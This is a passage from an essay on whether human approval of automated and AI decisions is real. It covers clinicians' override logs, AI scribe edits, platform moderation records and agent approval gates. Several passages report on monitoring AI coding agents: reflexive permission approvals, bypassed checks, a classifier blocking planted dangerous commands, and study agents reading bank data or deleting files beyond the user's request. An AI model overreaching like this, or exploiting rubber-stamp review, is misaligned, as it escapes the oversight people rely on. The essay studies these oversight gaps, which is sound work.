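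This matters more when the machine makes the proposal. A prescribing warning interrupts a doctor who has already chosen a drug, so overriding it is usually the quickest way to finish. But when Meyer reviews a refund that an AI agent has already drafted, the quickest way to finish is to approve it. If her company asks for a reason only when she rejects a refund, it will collect explanations for a handful of rejections and none for thousands of approvals. The requirement will also make rejecting a refund more work, which may discourage her from doing it.

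Newton and colleagues raise a similar concern about AI-generated warnings, speculating that clinicians might come to accept them automatically because the warnings are usually right. The doctors they interviewed seem to have used only conventional warnings, so this remains a hypothesis.

AI warnings can also be wrong. The 2025 review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes an independent test of a widely used model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model missed two-thirds of cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct, so a doctor who dismissed seven out of eight alerts could have judged every one correctly. The review also describes a different system, TREWS, for which patients' death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours. That difference may partly reflect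 clinicians responding faster to the patients they were best able to help. Even so, linking logged responses to patient outcomes is more useful than recording a reason chosen from a list.

### Whose decision the log records

A prescribing log records which account placed the order, but someone else may have chosen the drug. On a ward round, a senior doctor often decides and a junior doctor types. One of Newton and colleagues' participants explained clicking through warnings in such cases by saying "someone's told you to chart that med, so you just do it". *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* reports that prescribers observed at an English hospital were more likely to override warnings about blood clots during ward rounds than at other times. The observers could see who was present and who was giving instructions, which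 the log alone would not have shown.

Clinicians sometimes use the reason field to say that the decision was not theirs. One entry in Riyadh read "DR DECISOON" [sic]. At Wright and colleagues' sites, clinicians gave such reasons almost 53,000 times, including "defer to pharmacist" and "spoke with transplant service". The software did not necessarily notify the pharmacist, who could therefore appear in the record as responsible without knowing it.

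The rest of the medical record has similar problems. If a doctor leaves a workstation logged in and a nurse uses it, the audit log will name the doctor. If a human scribe types notes during a consultation from a separate account, the log can show who wrote the text and who signed it, but it can't if the scribe uses the doctor's login. A doctor who copies "lungs clear" from Monday's note into Tuesday's puts Tuesday's date on an examination that she may not have repeated. If software marks every test result on a page as reviewed when someone opens the page, the entries show only that someone opened it.

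Medicine also has an old and honest way of recording that no review took place. Doctors who dictated letters to a typist sometimes marked them "dictated but not read". The reader learns that the doctor supplied the words and that nobody with medical knowledge has checked the typing. The line doesn't excuse a mistake, and a doctor who prints it on everything may be using it to avoid work she should do. But a pharmacist who sees an odd dose in such a letter knows that it could be a typing error and can call to ask. If the tax office's template had carried a similar line, Pintarich's bank might have called to ask too.

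AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the note, which the clinician then signs. *One note in three* (2026) tested three of them on the same 142 consultations and found at least one verified failure in 31% of 565 notes. Many of the failures involved allergies or medication. Some notes of telephone calls described a physical examination, which could not have taken place. The rate ranged from 28% to 97% of sampled notes, depending on what counted as a failure. The audit covered drafts, so it doesn't show how many errors clinicians would have caught before signing.

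Logs can show how much clinicians change AI-drafted notes. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, the vendor reported edits for 960 notes. Physicians altered a median of 9% of the words and signed 143 notes (15%) without changing anything. The average share of words altered ranged from 2% to 69% across individual physicians. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026), which tracked changes in medical vocabulary, placed 175 of 207 clinicians in a middle group of editors and found four who made almost no changes.

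*Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* reports that doctors who reviewed 248 AI-drafted notes typically added 50 words to a note and deleted none. Adding what the software missed is useful, but an invented finding has to be deleted or corrected. The drafts may have contained few invented findings, or the doctors may have overlooked them. Only comparing the notes with recordings of the consultations could show which explanation is right.

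There is also evidence that clinicians do more than sign AI drafts. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* compared AI-assisted and conventional notes by 164 emergency clinicians who wrote both kinds. They spent a median of about 19 minutes actively editing an AI-assisted note and 18 minutes on a conventional one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The median for AI-assisted notes is unlikely to have been this high if most clinicians had signed drafts unread, though a few could have done so without changing it much.

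Edits don't prove that a review was useful either. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) had physicians check notes before authorising them, including notes by g-AMIE, an AI system that interviews patients. The physicians believed there was a clinically significant reason to edit in 40% of instances. But independent evaluators who compared the original and edited versions found no statistically significant improvement in the diagnoses or treatment plans. Many of the edits shortened the text. An edit does at least prove that somebody opened the note and changed it, which a signature alone does not.

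### Designing a better reason field

The most useful change to a reason field on an approval screen would be to link each promised follow-up to the action itself. If a doctor chooses "will monitor", the software can offer to order the test immediately and store the order with the override. Wright and colleagues recommend this, but only one of their ten sites had done it, and only for a few interactions. Likewise, if Meyer approves a refund because she "will check with the customer", the system could open a task for the call and later show whether she made it.

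The list of reasons should be short and specific to the case. It should leave out options such as "physician approved override" that only repeat the click, and it should let people say that they are giving no reason. Those entries look worse in an audit than a full column of plausible phrases, but a reader can tell what they mean. A required explanation is better kept for the few decisions where a mistake would be serious.

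If someone defers to a colleague, the software should send the case to that colleague and record the answer. Until the colleague answers, the log should show only that the first person deferred.

Somebody also has to read the reasons clinicians give for overriding warnings. A doctor who knows that a colleague will read her explanation the next day has less reason to type meaningless text such as "CCCC". *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes how this works at the university hospital in Leuven, where a pharmacist checks the explanations for overriding warnings about very severe interactions every day except Sunday. If the danger looks real, the pharmacist writes a recommendation in the patient's record, and also telephones the doctor if the risk may be severe. This is part of a wider checking service that takes half of one full-time post.

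In interviews for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, administrators tended to call a warning successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations. The clinicians who received the warnings wanted them to change patients' care. An organisation that uses the administrators' standard may see no need to act when clinicians repeatedly enter "will monitor" in a required field.

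Asking for reasons only when people disagree leaves acceptances unexplained, which is the larger gap. An organisation could ask for a short explanation in a random sample of acceptances, which would take far less time than asking every time. The question would have to be about the case, such as "What did the customer say was wrong with the order?", so that someone can check the answer against the complaint. If the question is "Why do you agree?", people are likely to answer with a stock phrase.

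## Testing reviewers with planted errors, approval rates and review times

Asking reviewers to explain a sample of their acceptances takes up their time. An organisation can learn something from its log instead, which already records how often and how quickly each person approves proposals. The organisation can also add deliberately wrong proposals to the queue and count how many each reviewer stops.

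### What a run of approvals is worth

If Meyer has approved the last 100 refunds she reviewed, an auditor may suspect that she has stopped reading them. The strength of that suspicion should depend on how many of the agent's proposals are bad. Suppose 2% are. A perfect reviewer, who rejects every bad proposal and no good ones, would approve 100 in a row only if all 100 were good, which has a probability of 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. A reviewer who approves everything would always produce the same run, so the run favours inattention over perfect review by about 7.5 to 1.

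Inattentive reviewers may be rare, so the auditor can't conclude that the odds are 7.5 to 1 against Meyer. If nine reviewers in ten are perfect and the tenth approves everything, there is a 46% chance that Meyer is the tenth after a run of 100 approvals. The company also seldom knows what share of proposals are bad. If the share is 0.2%, a perfect reviewer approves 100 in a row 82% of the time, so the run is weak evidence against Meyer, but at 5% that falls to about 0.6% of the time.

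A few rejections don't show that a reviewer is checking the proposals. If 2% of proposals are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 98%. Someone who rejects 2% at random has the same approval rate but stops, on average, only 2% of the bad proposals.

Approval rates for coding agents are in this range. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, can ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of these prompts, and its later article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. Anthropic suspects that many users click by reflex, though it also says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which a careful programmer would approve too. Users are evidently willing to say no, since they rejected 39% of Claude's plans. But a programmer may reject a safe plan because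 she wants the work done another way, so the two rates don't measure the same thing.

An approval rate also leaves out everything the agent does without asking. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covers another Anthropic study, reports that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%. But the interruption rate also rose with experience, from 5% to 9%. Some experienced users may have stopped approving each step and watched the work instead, which a log of approvals would not record.

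Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim, and 21% said they approve by default (respondents could choose several answers). A third said they had become less careful over time. These were volunteers describing their own behavior, so the true figures may well be worse. But 77% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Someone like that could approve 200 file-read requests, spending a second on each, and still stop a request that would delete a database.

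Salerno and colleagues conclude that software learning from past approvals shouldn't treat repeated clicks on "allow" as evidence that the user wants it to decide the same way in future, because the clicks may come from fatigue or a deadline.

### Counting what reviewers miss

An approval rate is hard to interpret because nobody knows which proposals were bad, so a company can plant some that it knows are bad. Meyer's company could add a plainly wrong refund to her queue, say €4,800 for a €48 order, presented like any other. The software would block the payment whatever she clicked, record her answer, and then tell her it was a test. If she rejected 15 of 20 such refunds, her estimated catch rate would be 75%.

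With so few tests, the estimate is rough. Suppose she catches none of the 20 errors. If her true catch rate is *p*, the probability of missing them all is (1 − *p*)²⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 14%. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that she catches no more than about 14% of errors like these, which is enough to reject a claim that she reviews refunds carefully. A score of 10 out of 20 is less informative, because the usual 95% interval runs from 27% to 73%.

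The test measures only how well a reviewer catches the kinds of error the company planted. A reviewer who notices a misplaced decimal point may still miss a forged receipt. The company also has to count the valid refunds the reviewer rejects, since someone who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

### Experiments with AI proposals

Researchers can also plant errors in a simulation, where a missed error harms nobody. In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues had primary care physicians review AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Some of the drafts contained errors, and the physicians missed many of them.

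Anthropic ran a much larger test of programmers' approvals. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous could run, because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command.

Each tester faced only one planted command, so the result is precise to within about two percentage points for the group but almost useless for judging any individual. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the difference, but the early and late results came from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

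Anthropic published these figures to support its decision to make "auto mode" the default for many customers. In auto mode, a second model checks the agent's actions, and that model blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were working in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code at risk, and might have been more careful on their own projects. Even so, their 13.6% catch rate would have to rise a lot before anybody would want to rely on it. The testers also added little to the model's check, stopping six of the 116 commands it let through.

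People outside the software industry did better on everyday tasks, though not well. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading her bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet. One group of 34 approved or denied each action. They let through 96 of 238 overreaching actions (40%) while completing 94% of the actions the task required.

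A second group saw only the actions that a model had picked out for human review. These included all seven overreaching actions, but people still approved 46% of them. A third group first wrote a standing rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that came back to them. Yan found no reliable difference in how much control the groups felt they had, so asking reviewers whether they felt in control would not have revealed the weaker protection.

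Not all of these approvals were lapses. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Of the 34 people who judged every action, 30 allowed the call, and many of them may have thought it was a good idea. Without that action, the group's miss rate falls from 40% to 32%. A planted case needs an answer that competent reviewers would agree on beforehand, because otherwise it measures their preferences as well as their attention.

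### Fake bombs in airport baggage

Airports have long planted errors in real work. In threat image projection, their X-ray machines occasionally add a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. British rules provide for this in cabin baggage screening, and QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* says the company has supported that programme for over 20 years.

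When a screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the machine immediately reveals whether it was a fake. If it was, she examines the bag again without the projected image, so the test doesn't let a real weapon through. The fakes usually appear in 1% to 4% of bags.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined whether the scores reliably measure screeners' performance. They used four years of results from one European airport, covering 1.2 million fake threats and 728 screeners. About 100 fake threats per person were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people and the rest is chance. This held only if the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them.

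Scores on the fakes also predicted which screeners would find real prohibited items in nearly 1,200 attempts by testers to carry them through the checkpoint. This is the best available evidence that planted errors can measure performance on real ones. But the screeners were doing a visual search task, whereas reviewing a refund or a shell command involves understanding what it would do. A company would therefore need to check whether scores on planted errors predict how well its own reviewers catch real ones.

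### When there was not enough time to read

Review times can sometimes refute a claim of review without any planted errors. If the number of cases multiplied by the shortest time in which anyone could read one exceeds the time worked, the reviewer can't have read them all. Suppose the log shows Meyer approving 400 refunds in an eight-hour day, and even a fast reader needs two minutes per complaint. Reading all the complaints would take 13 hours and 20 minutes, and she can have read at most 240 in eight hours. Either she approved at least 160 refunds without reading the complaints, or somebody else was using her account and some of the entries have the wrong name on them. The calculation can't identify which complaints she didn't read.

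To set the minimum review time, the company should time experienced people on real complaints and use the fastest time, not the average. Otherwise, Meyer can reply that she is quicker than most. The minimum must also fit the work recorded. Two minutes is reasonable if the entry records that she read the complaint, but too long if it records only that she compared two amounts. The exact minimum hardly matters for Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds per denial, because nobody can read a patient's file in that time.

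The same arithmetic cannot confirm that a review took place. If Meyer approved 40 refunds that day, she had an average of 12 minutes for each, but she may have spent most of the day in meetings and cleared the queue at five o'clock. Timestamps would show that she rushed, but they cannot show whether a reviewer who keeps a complaint open is reading it. Similarly, a long viewing time for a drug warning may mean that the doctor had left the room.

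Before an organisation promises that a person will check every case, it can calculate how long the checks will take. At two minutes each, 1,000 refunds a day take more than 33 hours to review, which is more than four people can do in eight-hour shifts even without a break. The ICO expects organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload and enough time, according to *Human review*, part of its guidance on auditing AI. One programmer told Salerno and colleagues in an interview, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests."

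*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* would use such evidence to change an agent's autonomy tier. At tier T2, a person approves every material action. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. An agent whose approvers consistently accept by reflex would count as T3, whatever its settings require.

The proposal's checks on review times and planted errors are more informative together. Four-second approvals look bad on their own, but if the same reviewer catches nine planted errors in ten, the cases are probably easy. If she catches none, the firm has good reason to treat her approvals as a formality. The draft circulated for comment in September 2026 says only that these indicators "may be important to consider".

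### Costs, side effects and surveillance

Each planted refund takes Meyer as long to review as a real one, and somebody has to write it. If one refund in 50 is a test, her workload rises by about 2%, which seems manageable, but she has to review 1,000 refunds to complete 20 tests. At 40 refunds a day, that takes five weeks. Testing therefore works poorly at low volumes. A manager who approves three large contracts a month would need years to produce a useful score, so having a colleague reread the contracts would be better.

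Tests also change the behaviour they measure. Airports use fake threats partly for this reason, because people are worse at spotting things they rarely see. The immediate feedback may also help motivate screeners. But the catch rate then describes reviewers who know they are being tested, so a company can't use it to defend approvals made before testing began. Reviewers may also start rejecting good proposals to be safe, which the company will notice only if it counts those rejections too.

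Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger note in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some projected images look artificial, which could undermine the technique. Buser and colleagues cite earlier research in which screeners judged about a third of the fake images unrealistic. A reviewer might spot a planted refund because its order number is out of sequence or the customer has no purchase history. Meyer could then catch every test but no real errors, and her score would be misleading.

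Staff are most likely to object that planted errors are a way of watching them. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores, and EU rules require extra training for anyone below a threshold. Treating people differently because of their scores is unfair when the samples are small. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors in the long run will score 70% or less on a test of 20 about one time in five. If a company had 50 such reviewers and disciplined everyone who scored 70% or less, it would discipline about ten of them by chance.

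Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, when a score has consequences for an individual. If 100 tests give a reliability of 0.7, the standard formula they used implies that reaching 0.8 would take about 170 tests and reaching 0.9 nearly 390, which is more than most companies will run on one refund manager.

Companies can get a useful answer with far fewer planted errors if they test the team as a whole rather than each reviewer. Twenty reviewers who each receive five planted errors give the company 100 results, enough to tell whether the approval step catches most errors or hardly any, and it doesn't need to store who missed what. The ICO lists a similar method, "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information, as an option for checking that a reviewer's input is meaningful. The company should tell staff that tests take place without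 saying which cases they are, as the airport in Buser's study did. It should also decide beforehand how to respond to a bad result. If a whole team misses most planted errors late in the day, shortening queues and cutting trivial prompts is more promising than warning the people who were on shift.

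## Existing records that must say whether a person or a machine decided

A company can use planted errors and review times to judge its reviewers only if its log shows which decisions people made. Several existing rules require organisations to record this in a typed field, which accepts only values from a fixed list or in a set format. The organisation must then enter a value such as "automated" or "not automated", instead of storing only a name and leaving readers to infer whether that person made the decision.

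The largest collection of such records comes from the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. A platform that removes a post or suspends an account must send the user a statement of reasons. It must also submit the statement, without personal data, to a public database that opened in September 2023. On the database's front page, the European Commission reports that 367 platforms submitted 3.8 billion statements in six months and that 43% of the decisions were fully automated.

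The European Commission's *API and Schema* documentation requires platforms to fill in two fields about automation. The first records whether software detected the content, "yes" or "no", and the second records whether the decision was fully automated, partially automated or not automated. The platform's own systems supply both values. The database rejects a statement if the decision field is empty or contains anything other than the three permitted values, but it accepts any of those three whether or not it is true.

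The database does not identify the reviewer. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), which applies ten questions about record quality to the format, accepts the platform's name as an answer to who decided. It found nothing in the format that would let a reader re-derive the decision. The public can therefore learn from a statement marked "not automated" that somebody at the platform decided, but not that person's job or what they looked at.

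### X's manual decisions

In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025) analysed all 353.12 million statements that eight large social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. They compared the statements with the platforms' transparency reports, which the DSA also requires and which give totals for a whole period.

X, formerly Twitter, marked both detection and decision as non-automated in every one of its statements. It also dated every decision to the day the user created the content. Yet in its transparency report for a partly overlapping period, X attributed 36.5% of its 56,000 actions on content and 74.3% of its 2 million actions on accounts to automated means.

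Both accounts could be true if X submitted only the decisions that people made. The database would then be incomplete, but each "not automated" label would be correct. The totals don't rule this out, since X submitted about 466,000 statements in 100 days and its report implies that people took roughly 550,000 actions in 54 days.

The other fields make this explanation unlikely. Almost all the actions in X's report were against accounts, mostly for spam and manipulation. But in the database, fewer than 30% of X's statements recorded the suspension of an account or a service, and 99.8% concerned "synthetic media", such as AI-generated images. The speed is also odd, because *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025), a study of 439 million statements, found that automated moderation went with faster enforcement, while manual moderation often meant longer delays.

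X's software may simply have filled several required fields with fixed values. The dates and automation values were uniform, and every statement gave illegality as the ground for the decision. Nobody outside X has shown that this happened. If it did, a programmer chose "not automated" once, and the software repeated it for hundreds of thousands of decisions without checking whether a person had made them. That would be large-scale phantom oversight, even though the statements name no individual.

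### What "partially automated" covers

According to Meta's transparency reports, software automatically removed 94% of the content that Facebook took down over about five months in 2023, and 98% of the content that Instagram took down. But in the database, both platforms marked most of their decisions as partially automated and none as fully automated.

Meta may be interpreting the database's guidance in good faith. The guidance says a decision is fully automated if the "entire decision-process" took place without human intervention, but Trujillo and colleagues could not find a definition of "decision-process". Meta says human reviewers assess the accuracy of its automated systems. If the process includes that work, Meta can call every decision partially automated. But by the same reasoning, hardly any system would count as fully automated, because people design these systems and presumably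 test them.

Trujillo and colleagues propose a narrower test. Under it, a platform would mark a decision as fully automated if software was involved and nobody directly took part in detecting or deciding on the particular post or account. The ICO's draft guidance contains a similar test.

Without such a test, "partially automated" can describe a post that a moderator examined after software flagged it, or one that no person ever saw. A user can't learn from the field whether anyone looked at her post before Facebook removed it. The technical documentation is also inconsistent. It lists three values for the decision field, but an example further down the page gives only "Yes" and "No" as valid.

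The ambiguity can't excuse X, because no reading of "not automated" covers a removal that software carried out by itself. Not all the discrepancies exaggerate the human role. In TikTok's report, software accounted for 45% of removals of non-advertising content, compared with 95% in the database. The two periods overlapped only partly, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Some implausible values may come from counting one human decision many times. On 5 October 2023, YouTube applied 732,400 restrictions, compared with 112,800 on a typical day. Almost all of them disabled advertisements, and YouTube marked these as non-automated. Reviewing each advertisement for ten seconds would have taken more than 2,000 hours, or about 250 people working eight-hour shifts. A few employees may have banned some advertisers, and software may then have disabled all their advertisements, though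 Google could perhaps have found enough reviewers to check each one.

A later spike fits that explanation. Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) found in *When Transparency Falls Short* that YouTube's statements on 30 September 2024 mostly concerned fraudulent advertising, and that YouTube marked the decisions as manual, unlike those on surrounding days. If a single ban produced thousands of these statements, "not automated" would be true of the ban but misleading about each advertisement. The format has no field that links statements arising from the same decision, so it has the same weakness as a log that records one click by Meyer as 212 approvals.

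### Three years of audits

The problems in X's data persisted. Tessa and colleagues examined 1.58 billion statements from March to October 2024, around the European Parliament elections. In the last 100 days, X still reported no delay and marked 99% of its moderation as purely manual. The difference from 2023 was not statistically significant.

They also found statements from four platforms that dated the moderation before the content was published. TikTok submitted more than 12,000 of these on a single day. They were only about 0.1% of that day's statements, but simply comparing the two dates would have caught them.

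*From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025), a study of Instagram, suggests one reason why the database and the reports disagree. Instagram reported terminating 18.0 million accounts in its third transparency report, but the database contained 12.6 million terminations for the same period. In its fourth report it gave 18.5 million, while the database contained 23.7 million. Sekwenz and colleagues report that, according to Instagram's own risk assessment, the company generated some of its database submissions afterwards from logging systems, not directly from the tools that moderators use.

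These figures are about counts, not automation, but a platform that reconstructs its statements from logs may also have to work out afterwards whether a person was involved. The accuracy of the result depends on the rule it uses. For example, a rule that treats every case in a moderator's queue as human-reviewed would mislabel the cases that software closed before she reached them.

In July 2025 the Commission introduced common templates for transparency reports and updated the database to match. The changelog in *API and Schema* lists new categories and keywords but no change to the automation fields. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined 630 million statements from the second half of 2025. X still marked nearly all its statements as non-automated, and Facebook and Instagram still had no fully automated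 ones.

Their comparison also supports the innocent explanation for Facebook, which may be describing much the same facts under two labels. When they counted partially and fully automated decisions together, Facebook's database entries and report differed relatively little.

The discrepancy in YouTube's advertising data is harder to explain. The share of actions recorded as automated was much higher in YouTube's report than in the database. Missing statements can't account for much of this difference, because the totals nearly match. The database contained 49.0 million actions that YouTube had taken on its own initiative under its terms, and the report gave 48.3 million.

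Enforcement has so far focused on matters other than the automation field. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, and Tessa and colleagues say it did so partly because of X's lack of transparency. By mid-2025, according to Sekwenz and colleagues, the Commission's investigations had not disclosed any specific infringement of the articles on statements of reasons and transparency reports. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over its paid blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data.

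The European Commission says in its *General FAQ* that it constantly monitors data quality and runs consistency checks. But the database doesn't contain the posts or the moderators' activity. Tessa, Amram and colleagues (2025) propose two further checks in *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*. The first compares the database with the transparency reports. This can reveal a contradiction but not which source is wrong, because the platform writes both. The second compares the database with the platform's internal data, which regulators and approved researchers can request under Article 40 of the DSA. To test the automation field, they would need the removed posts and records of what moderators opened and clicked.

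### The person or algorithm behind a trade

Financial regulators use a more detailed format. EU investment firms must report their trades to a national regulator, normally by the end of the next working day. Delegated Regulation 2017/590, which has applied since January 2018, sets out what the reports contain.

When a firm trades for itself or manages a client's money at its own discretion, Article 8 requires it to identify the person or computer algorithm within the firm that decided to buy or sell. Article 9 requires the firm to identify the person or algorithm that determined how to carry out the trade, for example by choosing the exchange. Because these are separate fields, the report can show both a fund manager who decided to buy a share and an algorithm that chose where to buy it. A single "decided by" field would leave one of them out.

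The firm must give each algorithm an identifier that is unique to that set of code or trading strategy, use it consistently and never reassign it. A regulator who finds a suspicious pattern can then search for other trades by the same algorithm. The firm enters a special value when someone outside the firm, such as the client, decided how to carry out the trade, so a reader can distinguish these trades from ones where somebody forgot to fill in the field.

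The format is less informative when a person and an algorithm share the work. Article 9 requires the firm to name whichever was primarily responsible for carrying out the trade, using criteria it has set in advance, which makes it harder to choose whom or what to blame after a loss. But depending on the firm's criteria, a trader who accepts almost everything an algorithm suggests may still be reported as the one responsible.

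The firm writes the report, and Article 15 requires it to regularly compare its trading records with samples of its reports that the regulator supplies. That comparison can catch errors introduced between the trading desk and the regulator. If the desk's software had attached the wrong trader's code, both copies would contain the same error. Trading venues also keep these codes with their order records, but they get them from the firm.

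### Who was driving

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate on suitable roads while the driver does something else. A car approved under it must have a recorder that logs when the system starts and stops, when it prompts the driver to take over, and when it begins an emergency manoeuvre. Each entry has a date, a time to the second and, where relevant, a reason. For example, the log shows whether the driver switched the system off or overrode it by steering.

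A request for the driver to take over is comparable to Meyer's refund because both involve a waiting period. If the driver doesn't respond, the system must normally wait at least ten seconds after the request before it begins to stop the car. The regulation calls this stop a minimum risk manoeuvre. The recorder logs it as a separate event, so nobody reading the log would mistake the driver's silence for a decision to take over, whereas Meyer's silence appeared as an approval.

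The recorder doesn't directly identify who was driving. Anyone reading the record has to infer this from the sequence of events, and can get it wrong if the system stops shortly before a crash. In 2022 the American road safety agency NHTSA reported such a pattern with Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system outside this regulation. In 16 crashes into emergency and road maintenance vehicles, Autopilot had stopped controlling the car, on average, less than a second before impact. A record of only whether the system was on at impact would make it look as if the driver had been in charge. The UN format gives investigators the time of each request and each deactivation, although times to the second are coarse for events this close together.

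The car's own software writes the log. Approval authorities examine the system before the manufacturer can sell it, and the regulation requires the stored data to be protected against tampering. After a crash, national law determines who may read the log. The sensor data can still be misleading, because a passenger who grabs the wheel may produce the same "steering override" entry as the driver. No entry shows whether the driver had understood the traffic before taking over.

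### Test results that nobody reviewed

Medical laboratories release many routine results without a person looking at them, a practice called autoverification. The software might release a potassium result if it falls within a set range, the instrument raised no warning and the value is plausible given the patient's previous test. It holds other results for a technologist to review.

The College of American Pathologists, which accredits laboratories, requires the computer's audit trail to identify every result released in this way, with the date and time. The 2022 edition of ISO 15189, the international standard for medical laboratories, instead requires a laboratory to be able to identify the results that its software selected for manual review and, as appropriate, to look up when the review took place and who carried it out.

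Marking both reviewed and automatically released results is safer. If a laboratory marks only reviewed results, an unmarked one may have gone out automatically, or the system may have lost the record of its review. If it marks only automatic releases, one that is missing its mark looks as though a technologist examined it.

The laboratory's information system writes these entries, and inspectors can check them when they assess the laboratory. As a further safeguard, both sets of rules require laboratories to test the release criteria before using them, to show that the software will release the right results without a person looking at each one.

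The label can fail if the system posts automatic releases under the account of whichever technologist is logged in. A separate account for the software prevents this. It doesn't help with results the software holds back, which a busy technologist might release in a batch without reading.

### What a signature means

American drug companies have had to state the meaning of their electronic signatures since 1997. The rule, 21 CFR 11.50, applies to electronic records that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires. A signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time of signing, and the meaning of the signature, "such as review, approval, responsibility, or authorship". All three must also appear when someone displays or prints the record.

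Most approval logs leave out what each signature means. Suppose a chemist writes a test report, a colleague checks the calculations and a manager approves the batch of medicine. If the log listed only their three names, a reader would have to guess who did what.

The same regulation requires each signature to belong to one person. Companies must also link each signature to its record so that nobody can copy it to another record by ordinary means. A signature that doesn't use biometrics, such as a fingerprint, needs two components, for example a username and a password. In one continuous session, the signer needs both for the first signature but only one for the rest, which makes it quicker to sign many records but also easier to sign them without reading them.

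The company's software writes the signature, often with a meaning the company has preset for that step. FDA inspectors can examine the records and the audit trail, and may discover that several employees share a login, which the agency treats as a violation because it can no longer tell who acted. They will find it harder to show that a person who signed for "review" reviewed nothing. If the only button on the screen applies the meaning "reviewed and approved", the signer can't record that she only checked the batch number.

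### What a typed field achieves without an outside check

A typed field makes an organisation commit to a claim that can turn out to be wrong. Trujillo and colleagues could compare X's statements with its report because X had to choose a value for every decision. If the database had required only the name of the responsible department, they would have had no claim about automation to test. A typed field also helps an organisation that wants accurate records, because programmers have to think about what happens when nobody answers.

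A careless programmer can set the field to a permitted value that is false, and readers may trust it more because it looks official. Making the field compulsory can even encourage false entries. The DSA's list has no value for "unknown", so a platform that can't tell whether a person was involved still has to pick one of the three answers.

Each of the five formats would accept a false entry that only some other record could expose.

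| Format | A false or misleading entry it would accept | A record that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| DSA statement | "Not automated" for a removal by software | The platform's logs of what moderators opened |
| Securities report | A trader's code on an algorithm's decision | The trading system's log of what generated the order |
| Automated car | "Steering override" when a passenger grabbed the wheel | Video from inside the car |
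| Laboratory result | A technologist's code on an automatic release | The log of results that she displayed |
| Drug-industry signature | "Review" of a document that the signer never opened | The log of who opened the document |

In most of these cases, the organisation that wrote the entry also holds the record that could show that the entry is wrong. A regulator that can demand that record can check much more than a member of the public who downloads the entries. But the second record helps only if a different process produced it, because two reports drawn from the same faulty log will match even when both are wrong.

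Meyer's company could add a field called "decided_by_type", with the values "person", "timer" and "rule". But if the programmer set it to "person" whenever "approved_by" contained a name, the refund at 14:47 would have a false type as well as a false name, and the monthly summary for the auditors would count it as a human decision.

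## How AI agent software records approvals

Some AI agents already have a field like "decided_by_type". Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can both log a "tool_decision" event when an action is allowed or refused, including the source of that decision. Whether the recorded source is accurate depends on what the software does after the agent proposes an action and before the action runs.

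### From a proposed action to a log entry

An AI model needs other software to pay a refund. It writes a tool call, a structured request such as "refund €4,800 on this order". The harness, the software that runs the agent, then applies checks to determine whether to carry out the request. These checks form an approval gate. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a gate with three stages. It first applies rules that forbid dangerous actions, then rules that allow low-risk ones, and sends everything else to a person. The paper classifies actions by how much damage a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it.

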